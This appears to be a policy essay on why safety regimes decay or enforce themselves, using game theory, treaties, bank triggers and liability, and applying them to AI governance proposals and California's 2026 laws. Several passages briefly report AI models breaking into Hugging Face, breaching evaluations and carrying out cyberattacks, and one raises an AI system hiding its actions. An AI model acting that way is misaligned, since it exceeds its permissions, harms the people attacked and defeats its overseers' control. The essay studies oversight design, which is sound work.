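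Hindsight also makes the estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami look like a clear warning, but in 2008 TEPCO had experts who doubted it. Japanese courts acquitted the company's former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. The acquittals do not contradict the parliamentary inquiry, because a criminal conviction requires more certainty than a judgement that a regulator should have acted sooner. But they do show that the danger was less obvious at the time than it seems in the inquiry's account.

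The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, well above what estimates at the time required. Tohoku Electric had the same regulator as TEPCO, so weak regulation did not make the Fukushima disaster inevitable. The lower offshore death rate in European waters is also a useful comparison, because it covers the same years and often the same international companies. The official American inquiry considered different regulation the most likely explanation. But the comparison is mostly about ordinary workplace deaths, and a company can prevent falls and still be unprepared for a blowout.

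Commercial aviation is the strongest evidence that safety regimes do not simply decay. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers' employees since the middle of the last century, and flying has become far safer over that time. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimate that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, training and air traffic control contributed, so these figures cannot show that delegation made flying safer, but they do show that delegation need not make an industry more dangerous.

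Airlines and manufacturers learn from a steady supply of minor failures. Pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment, independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and the same aircraft model flies thousands of times a week. A fatal crash also costs the manufacturer orders and compensation, so the firm that could have prevented it bears much of the harm. The 737 MAX crashes followed Boeing's decision to keep important information from the people who were supposed to check it, at a time when the commercial reward for avoiding pilot training was unusually large.

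### When the first failure may be the last

All these regimes had a chance to recover, because the public learned from a disaster that a safeguard had weakened, and the country still had a government, courts and engineers who could repair it. How useful that chance is depends on how much harm the disaster does first.

Suppose a safeguard leaves a 1% chance of disaster in its first year, and decay adds one percentage point each year after that. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 43%, compared with about 10% if the safeguard had kept its original strength. If the country fully repairs the safeguard after each disaster, it suffers serious losses but returns to a 1% risk. If the first disaster is irreversible, the repair comes too late to help.

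Records of regimes that recovered make decay look less serious than it would be for a risk that could kill most people or permanently remove human control. Averages are also misleading for such a risk. Aviation became 39 times safer partly because earlier crashes revealed what to fix, and the public was willing to keep flying while the industry learned. Nobody could accept that method for a disaster of this kind.

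Smaller failures may still come first, as they did with AI in 2026. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic halted some evaluations after breaches by its own models. It is encouraging that the companies responded to incidents from which everyone could recover. But the historical cases suggest that people can draw the wrong lesson from surviving. NASA took each shuttle's return as evidence that damaged seals were tolerable. Japan's regulators left the most important precautions voluntary even after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. After the first MAX crash, the FAA had an estimate of many more deaths but let the planes keep flying.

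A near miss is also only useful if it resembles the eventual disaster. Companies could learn from the small spills of 1975 to 2009 how to prevent small spills, but little about how to seal a well under 5,000 feet of water. Similarly, noticing that an AI system has broken into a company may not prepare its owners for a system that hides what it is doing. Where nobody can rely on a useful warning, regulators have to act on evidence that the safeguard itself is weakening, such as fewer inspectors per well, postponed checks or a growing share of delegated decisions. They could also set the response in advance, as automatic bank-capital triggers do, so that the people who benefited from a quiet year could not dismiss the evidence.

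## What makes a safeguard enforce itself?

A response that lawmakers fix in advance helps only if somebody still wants to carry it out when the time comes. A safeguard is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given what the others will do. It does not rely on the goodwill of an outside enforcer. In the two-firm example, both firms dropped the safeguard in a single round because each earned 3 more by doing so. Repeated dealings or a penalty can reverse that choice, and the same payoffs can be used to calculate how much repetition or how large a penalty is needed.

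### When future losses outweigh the gain

Suppose the firms choose every period whether to keep the safeguard. Each keeps it until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first gains 3 once, by earning 13 instead of 10, and loses 2 in every later period, when it earns 8 instead of 10.

How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what 1 earned next period is worth today. Keeping the safeguard is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 13 + 8δ/(1 − δ). Keeping pays at least as well when

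10 ≥ 13(1 − δ) + 8δ, or δ ≥ 0.6.

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. A firm might value next year's money at 95% of this year's but see a 40% chance that the race will be over by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it cheats. If a race ends in a decisive prize, the threat of later losses is weakest near the finish.

Firms can punish only the breaches they notice. If a breach stays hidden for k periods, the cheat earns 13 in each of them before its earnings fall to 8, and the safeguard holds only if δᵏ ≥ 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.9, it survives a delay of four periods (0.9⁴ = 0.66) but not five (0.9⁵ = 0.59). A less patient firm, with a yearly discount factor of 0.5, would cheat unless it expected rivals to find out within about nine months.

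Slow punishment has the same effect as slow detection. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization, whose rules let it retaliate only after a panel ruling and an appeal. The United States lifted the tariffs in late 2003, shortly before European tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus were due to start. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Scott Barrett (2008) uses the case as an example of a treaty that works, because the threat of retaliation was enough to get the tariffs lifted. He adds that the long delay was probably why the United States found it worthwhile to break the rules.

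The threat must also be believable. After a breach both firms earn 8, and they could return to 10 by forgiving each other. If each expects to be forgiven at once, cheating costs nothing. Punishment doesn't have to last forever, though. At a discount factor of 0.9, one period of punishment costs the cheater 1.8 in today's terms, which is less than the 3 it gained, but two periods cost 3.42. The firms can therefore agree to end the punishment after two periods, provided they can resist ending it sooner.

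Even patient firms may never start to cooperate. If each expects the other to drop the safeguard in every period, its best reply is to drop it too, whatever the discount factor. Punishing a breach by dropping the safeguard also harms bystanders, because both firms then work without it. This makes the punishment a poor threat when the safeguard prevents catastrophes.

### How large must a fine be?

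A fine can hurt the cheat and leave the safeguard in place. In a single round, it cancels the gain of 3 from cheating if

chance of detection × fine ≥ 3.

With a 20% chance of detection, the fine must be at least 15, more than the 13 the cheat earns. A firm with no other assets could not pay it. If the state can take at most 13, it has to catch at least 23% of cheats.

The European Union's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could save $1 billion a year by skipping a required precaution. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so with a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $300 million. The fine would deter the developer only if the chance of being caught were above two-thirds. If skipping the precaution saved $2 billion, the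 largest fine would be too small to deter the developer even if detection were certain.

The European Commission can also ask a provider that breaches its duties to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and customers may leave. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose much more from exclusion than from a 3% fine. The 3% cap on fines looks adequate for cheap duties such as keeping technical records, but to enforce expensive ones the Commission would probably need to threaten to exclude the developer from the market.

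All of this depends on an agency willing to impose the penalty, and regulatory capture or fear of losing an employer can make it less willing. Between countries, there may be no such agency.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

A country can refuse to join a treaty and can usually leave one. A worked example based on Barrett's research, in a paper for the FAO (the United Nations' food and agriculture agency), shows how this limits what a treaty can achieve. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution a country cuts benefits every country by 10, but only the country making the cut pays for it, and each further unit costs more than the last. Acting alone, each country cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximise their combined benefit, so three members would cut 120 units each and ten would cut 400 each.

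| Countries in the treaty | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins the first two or stays out, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining the three members but 6,200 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. With 100 countries and the same formulas, the treaty still has three members and achieves about 0.1% of the possible gain.

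When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by cutting less. But this punishment is too small to deter a country that avoids the cost of its own large cuts by leaving. The members could threaten to abandon the treaty altogether, but they would not want to carry out that threat.

An earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), reached the same conclusion from two models. One works like the example above. In the other, countries interact indefinitely, and a punishment counts only if they would not prefer to renegotiate it away. In both models, treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Later studies predict treaties that *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes as "either small or shallow".

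Climate treaties fit this description. Nearly every country joined the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, and Barrett calls compliance with it perfect, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required modest cuts from some countries. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and other sinks as a condition of joining. Negotiators kept them in by accepting smaller cuts. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

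### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that is both large and deep. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Barrett (1999) includes ozone protection among the problems whose basic form resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since every country benefits from cuts that others pay for.

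The treaty also required its members to stop importing CFCs, and later some products containing them, from countries that had not joined. This weakened the incentive to stay out. Suppose joining costs a country 3, and each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.5. With four members, staying out costs 2, so the country does not join, but with eight members it costs 4, so the country joins. Once more than six countries have joined, each new member gives the rest a stronger reason to follow. In the ten-country example without trade bans, each new member made staying out more attractive.

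By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed, because most countries joined before anyone had to use the restrictions against them. The problem was also easier to solve than climate change. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, and a fund set up in 1990 paid poorer countries' costs. The restrictions probably mattered most for countries that might have built factories to supply everyone else.

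Universal membership did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. The breach lasted for years, but anyone with the right instruments could detect it by sampling the air, without permission from the country responsible.

### Nordhaus's climate club

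Nordhaus studied whether a trade penalty could also hold a climate treaty together. Members of his proposed "climate club" keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions, each considering only its own welfare.

His example for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25 a ton and a club that already includes the other high-income countries.

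| Yearly effect on the United States | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out than joining if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one.

In the simulations, no region joins without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 2% tariff is enough for full participation. At $50, a 5% tariff captures more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because most regions prefer paying the tariff to joining, and a club with few members imposes little penalty.

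The club fails at high prices because the cost of membership rises with the carbon price while the tariff stays the same. With full participation, a price of $25 cuts emissions by 18% and a price of $100 cuts them by 72%. In Nordhaus's basic equations, costs rise with the square of the cut, so the larger cut costs about 16 times as much. A capped fine has the same weakness, because it may be large enough to protect a cheap safeguard but not an expensive one.

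Members have more reason to impose a tariff than to carry out a threat to abandon an agreement. Nordhaus says that abandoning it would "punish the punishers". A large importer, however, can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business.

This advantage depends on outsiders not retaliating, which Nordhaus assumes. He would amend trade law to forbid retaliation, but countries would have to agree to that first. He describes the results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal, and warns of the danger to the world trading system. Iverson (2024) finds a less ambitious version that needs less cooperation. The United States and the European Union set a carbon price together, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. This achieves one-third of the efficient cut in emissions, or four and a half times the cut countries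 would make without coordination.

Nordhaus also leaves out sudden catastrophes. If one country's departure would push the world over a fatal threshold, that country has a selfish reason to stay. He thinks such an agreement might withstand one country leaving but not several moving in and out. A country would also need to know where the threshold was, and might leave if it thought it had room to spare.

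### Automatic triggers for weak banks

Fines and tariffs work only if officials impose them. During the American banking troubles of the 1980s, regulators often hesitated. GAO's *Bank Supervision* reported in 1991 that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were also more likely to improve when regulators had used their strongest powers.

Congress responded that year with "prompt corrective action", a set of measures that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. The measures aimed to limit regulators' freedom to wait and hope that the bank would recover. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the capital tiers that applied during the financial crisis. The table leaves out one ratio that regulators also checked.

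| Tier | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Usually 4% or more | Limits on some expensive, unstable deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
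| Critically undercapitalised | – | 2% or less, on a narrower definition | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three tiers, and 270 of them failed. Each failure cost the deposit insurance fund money, although Congress had meant the triggers to prevent such losses in most cases. The typical loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without reaching a trigger, with a typical loss of 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the triggers appeared to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

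The triggers worked too late because a bank's capital falls only as the bank records losses, and a borrower stops paying long before the bank records the whole loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that would later fail and 1% at comparable healthy banks. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5% had been on a regulators' watch list within two years of failure, typically for 631 days before they failed. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28% had received no other enforcement action until their last 90 days.

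Congress removed regulators' discretion at the end of the process but left it at the beginning, where it mattered more. The 1991 law also told regulators to set standards for things like management and loan quality, but let them decide whether to demand a plan from a bank that fell short. GAO found that regulators made limited use of their power to demand these plans.

The comparison of failed banks may miss some of the triggers' benefit because it leaves out any bank that survived by holding extra capital to stay clear of the tiers. Officials told GAO that banks often did hold extra capital. They also said that the closure rule helped state regulators shut banks despite pressure to wait, and that advance notice brought higher bids for the failed banks. These are the regulators' own views, and GAO could not measure how many failures the rule had prevented.

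GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, which might be based on bad loans or a heavy concentration in one kind of lending. Earlier triggers would also catch some healthy banks. Bankers used GAO's findings to argue that regulators gave capital too much weight, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. Regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2015, but Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023. Its capital ratios did not include large losses on bonds it had not yet sold, and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

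### Reforms that create their own defenders

A later Congress can also repeal the law behind an automatic rule. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms in six policy areas after Congress had passed them. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that these reforms served the general public, had no powerful groups behind them and often went against politicians' own incentives. The public that benefited from them resembles the citizens in Stigler's account, who each have too little at stake to defend a rule.

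Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbies, and give new groups a reason to defend the change. Airline deregulation did both. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984, so airlines that wanted protection no longer had an agency to ask. Meanwhile, airlines had invested in rebuilding their routes around large hubs, and new low-fare carriers had entered the market. A return to regulated fares would have made much of their investment worthless.

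The Tax Reform Act of 1986 abolished many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the committees that granted tax breaks kept their power, and few businesses had made investments that depended on the breaks staying abolished. Congress soon began adding new ones. A 1996 law was supposed to wean farmers off subsidies, but when crop prices fell two years later, Congress voted for emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored subsidies linked to prices.

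A safety rule can create defenders in the same way that airline deregulation did. Suppose a testing requirement costs a firm $20 million a year, of which $12 million is the cost of a laboratory it has already built and cannot sell. Repealing the rule would save the firm only $8 million a year, and it would let newcomers compete without building a laboratory. If the firm earns more than $8 million a year because the rule deters newcomers, it will lobby to keep the rule. Companies that sell testing to the industry would probably join it.

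Six cases are too few to show how often such groups save a reform, and the groups are easier to identify afterwards than to predict. They can also lose their reason to defend a reform. A 1990 law gave power plants tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so a plant that cut its emissions early owned valuable permits and had a reason to defend them. But after a 2008 court ruling and new federal rules, the permits were almost worthless by 2012. Other regulations and cheap natural gas helped keep emissions falling, so the public kept the protection even though the market meant to sustain it had collapsed.

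Defenders may also want to keep a rule for the wrong reasons. The firm with the laboratory would oppose a cheaper and better test that made its laboratory unnecessary. This resembles Stigler's original complaint that industries use regulation to keep rivals out.

### The cost of rigidity

A rule that competitors cannot weaken may also be hard to correct when it is wrong. In 1958 the Delaney Clause, an amendment to American food law, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. This left regulators little room to give way to industry or to consider how large the risk was. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban after a public outcry and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a process that does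 not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

The value of locking in a rule depends on how likely the rule is to be right. Suppose a flexible rule that is right and still needed has a 40% chance of being repealed under competitive pressure, and that repeal would do 100 units of harm. A locked rule can't be repealed, but if it is wrong, it will do 60 units of harm because nobody can correct it. If experts are 90% sure the rule is right, the expected harm is 36 units with a flexible rule and only 6 with a locked one. If they are 50% sure, it is 20 units with a flexible rule and 30 with a locked one. Locking in a rule therefore makes more sense for a well-understood danger than for a new one.

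Lawmakers can also make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. Under prompt corrective action, regulators can move a bank into a lower tier if its practices are unsafe, even if its capital ratios look good. They cannot use this discretion to excuse a weak bank, though they can still fail to use it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. In 1990 and 1992 they used this procedure to turn a planned halving of CFC use into an almost complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996. They also allowed narrow exemptions, such as for CFCs in asthma inhalers. Countries seeking one had to show that the use was necessary for health and had no adequate substitute, and the inhaler exemptions ended as CFC-free inhalers replaced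 the old ones.

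## Which self-enforcing designs are proposed for AI, and would they hold?

No AI safeguard yet works like the Montreal Protocol, but researchers and legislators have proposed several that borrow parts of it. Under some, a promise would take effect only when rivals join. Others would make careless developers pay, license private companies to check them, help more people expose a breach, or build checks into the chips that train AI. A government choosing between them would want to know who could repeal each one, who would defend it, how soon a breach would be discovered, whether the penalty would exceed the gain, and what would happen if a major country refused to take part.

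### Promises that depend on rivals

A firm that would keep a safeguard if its rival did can promise to keep it on that condition. Suppose the firms in the two-firm example can sign a contract that takes effect only once both have signed. If both sign, they keep the safeguard and each earns 10. Otherwise, both drop it and each earns 8, so signing cannot leave a firm worse off than refusing.

A firm still has no reason to sign if it expects its rival to refuse. In 1998, in work on funding public goods, the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested paying those who sign if too few others join. If a government promised 1 to a lone signatory, that firm would earn 9 instead of 8, and the government would pay nothing if both firms signed.

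With more firms, an agreement needs a rule for how many must join before it takes effect. If all five leading developers must join, any one of them can block the agreement or demand concessions in return for signing. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Once the United States refused, the treaty could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. If only four of the five developers must join, each would prefer to be the one that stays out, because it could keep racing while the others are careful.

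*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when an AI developer's model fails an agreed test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers study the danger, add precautions and resume once they reach an agreed standard. The arrangement could rely on public pressure, a contract, a single auditor that all the developers use, or a legal duty.

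An agreement to pause based on test results removes the competitive disadvantage of pausing if every serious rival joins. However, a developer that does not want to pause can interpret its test results generously, and a signatory could also cheat in secret. Each firm could deposit a bond that it would lose for a breach, but if breaches were hard to detect, the bond, like a fine, would have to be much larger than the gain from cheating.

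By early December 2026, the leading developers had announced no contract of this kind. Anthropic's policy includes delays that depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic can change the policy on its own. American antitrust law makes a binding joint pause risky unless Congress passes an exemption.

### Damages for near misses

A court cannot make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the larger risk that the developer took.

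Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion, so the expected harm is $5 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability for the catastrophe is only $10 million. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident first. If the court adds $25 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected liability rises by $5 billion, which matches the expected harm.

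The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right sum would be $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victims' losses will be constitutional. If the smaller accident cost its victims $200 million, an award of $25 billion would be 125 times their loss. A developer facing such a bill would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

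A start-up worth $500 million could not pay $25 billion. The most it could expect to lose from the smaller accident is $100 million, or 2% of the harm it risks, so it could take a risk that a larger rival would not. Weil therefore also recommends compulsory insurance. An insurer would charge a premium that reflected the danger, and a start-up that could not afford it would have to make its model safer or keep it off the market. California and some other states forbid insurance against punitive damages and would also have to change that rule.

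Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes nuclear power as a model for AI. American operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore stands to lose money if another is careless, and since the Three Mile Island accident the operators have run an institute that inspects them all. But Congress also capped the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion, and Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, several times that cap.

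An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an auditor does, because it loses money if it misjudges the client. But the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their clients safer, since they can raise the premium or refuse to cover the risk instead. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If no insurer would cover AI, a law that made insurance compulsory would stop releases unless the government provided the cover.

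Courts enforce liability, and they are harder for an industry to capture than an agency because the industry would have to influence many judges and juries. Liability also covers foreign developers that have sales or property in the country. It does little about a developer that operates entirely elsewhere, and legislatures can cap it, as Congress did for nuclear power.

Parts of this design already exist. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. New EU rules extend strict product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, although the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.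 But neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to insure against catastrophes.

### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose dividing a regulator's work between government and private companies. Government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed those targets.

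Hadfield and Clark want a faster alternative to ordinary rule-making. In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) cite a government study which found that American agencies took about four years on average to finish a rule, and nearly 14 in one case. They blame layers of procedure that well-funded firms have learned to exploit. Unlike Hadfield and Clark, they would reform public agencies rather than use private regulators. They propose simplifying rule-making and letting agencies require licences for digital products before sale.

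A market for regulators could also repeat the problem of New York's garages, because a developer that chooses its regulator can choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat to withdraw licences, which works only if government can do without the regulator it punishes. In 2005 American prosecutors settled a criminal case against the accounting firm KPMG, partly because its collapse would have left only three large auditors. Government would face the same difficulty with the few groups able to test the most advanced AI models.

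Whether private regulation works also depends on how government pays the regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which government rewards private regulators only for catching unsafe developers. Developers learn how closely regulators are looking and adjust, so regulators have little reason to improve. Outcomes in the model are better if government pays regulators unless they miss something they should have found. For catastrophic risks, however, government may not learn what a regulator missed until it is too late. It would have to judge regulators by substitute measures, which brings back the problem of metric gaming.

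A Californian bill, SB 813, began close to this proposal but moved away from it as legislators amended it. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over models that a private regulator had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed the certification, the presumption and finally the commission.

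Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and can suspend them for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. No developer has to hire one, but a developer that does may choose and pay its verifier, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

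Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a companion law, AB 1405, that is compulsory for auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws will have to register with the state. An auditor may not check its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past year.

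Dropping the immunity probably helped the public, since a developer could have gained protection from lawsuits by choosing a lenient certifier. But the final law also omits the duty to submit to a regulator and meet a required outcome, which made Hadfield and Clark's proposal a safeguard. Until a developer volunteers, the law blocks none of the four channels. Lawmakers had similarly weakened SB 53 a year earlier, removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

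After the summer's security breaches, Newsom asked Hadfield and three other experts how to strengthen these laws. His administration published their advice in a report in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the report's main proposals, which would restore the compulsory parts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would have to give the state their unredacted findings.

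| | Hadfield and Clark | SB 813 as signed | November 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers achieve? | Outcomes that government sets | Nothing new | Baseline standards that the state sets |
| Must they use a verifier? | Yes | No | Yes, throughout training and release |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer | Possibly state officials |
| What can happen to a lax verifier? | It loses its licence | It loses its designation | It loses its licence |

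If state officials assigned verifiers, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with repeat business, much as in the Gujarat experiment. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. The report also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design more capable AI.

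None of this was law at the start of December. Four legislators had drafted bills, and Newsom planned an executive order to prepare agencies for them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put independent verification and shutdown powers into law quickly.

### Many people who can raise the alarm

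Employees, customers and outside experts can still expose an industry that has captured one agency. Employees usually know about problems first. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to accept anonymous reports of danger and not to punish the people who make them.

SB 53 now protects frontier developers' employees who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These employees can supply evidence that a company leaves out, which matters because the law lets developers design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims, the approach that Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes. Proposals in California's November report would extend the protection to contractors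 and former employees. They would also shorten the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

Rewards can make speaking up worthwhile for whistleblowers, while protection only keeps them from ending up worse off. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in health care, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. For AI, a share of the fine would be worth little while fines are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield $300,000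 at the highest rate, which may not compensate a senior researcher for a lost career.

Private lawsuits can spread enforcement beyond government agencies, as in American environmental laws that let citizens sue polluters when an agency fails to act. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties. Adding a private right to sue would make it harder to neutralise the law by appointing a friendly official, but it would also attract weak claims. Private suits, such as the subscribers' antitrust suit, might also discourage companies from taking precautions together.

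Companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the danger behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can watch training, the use of unreleased models and how staff respond to warnings. This makes metric gaming harder, because a good score alone would not satisfy such an evaluator.

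In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had received access similar to that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and many internal tools. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect things like customers' data. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level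 access*.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that puts six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

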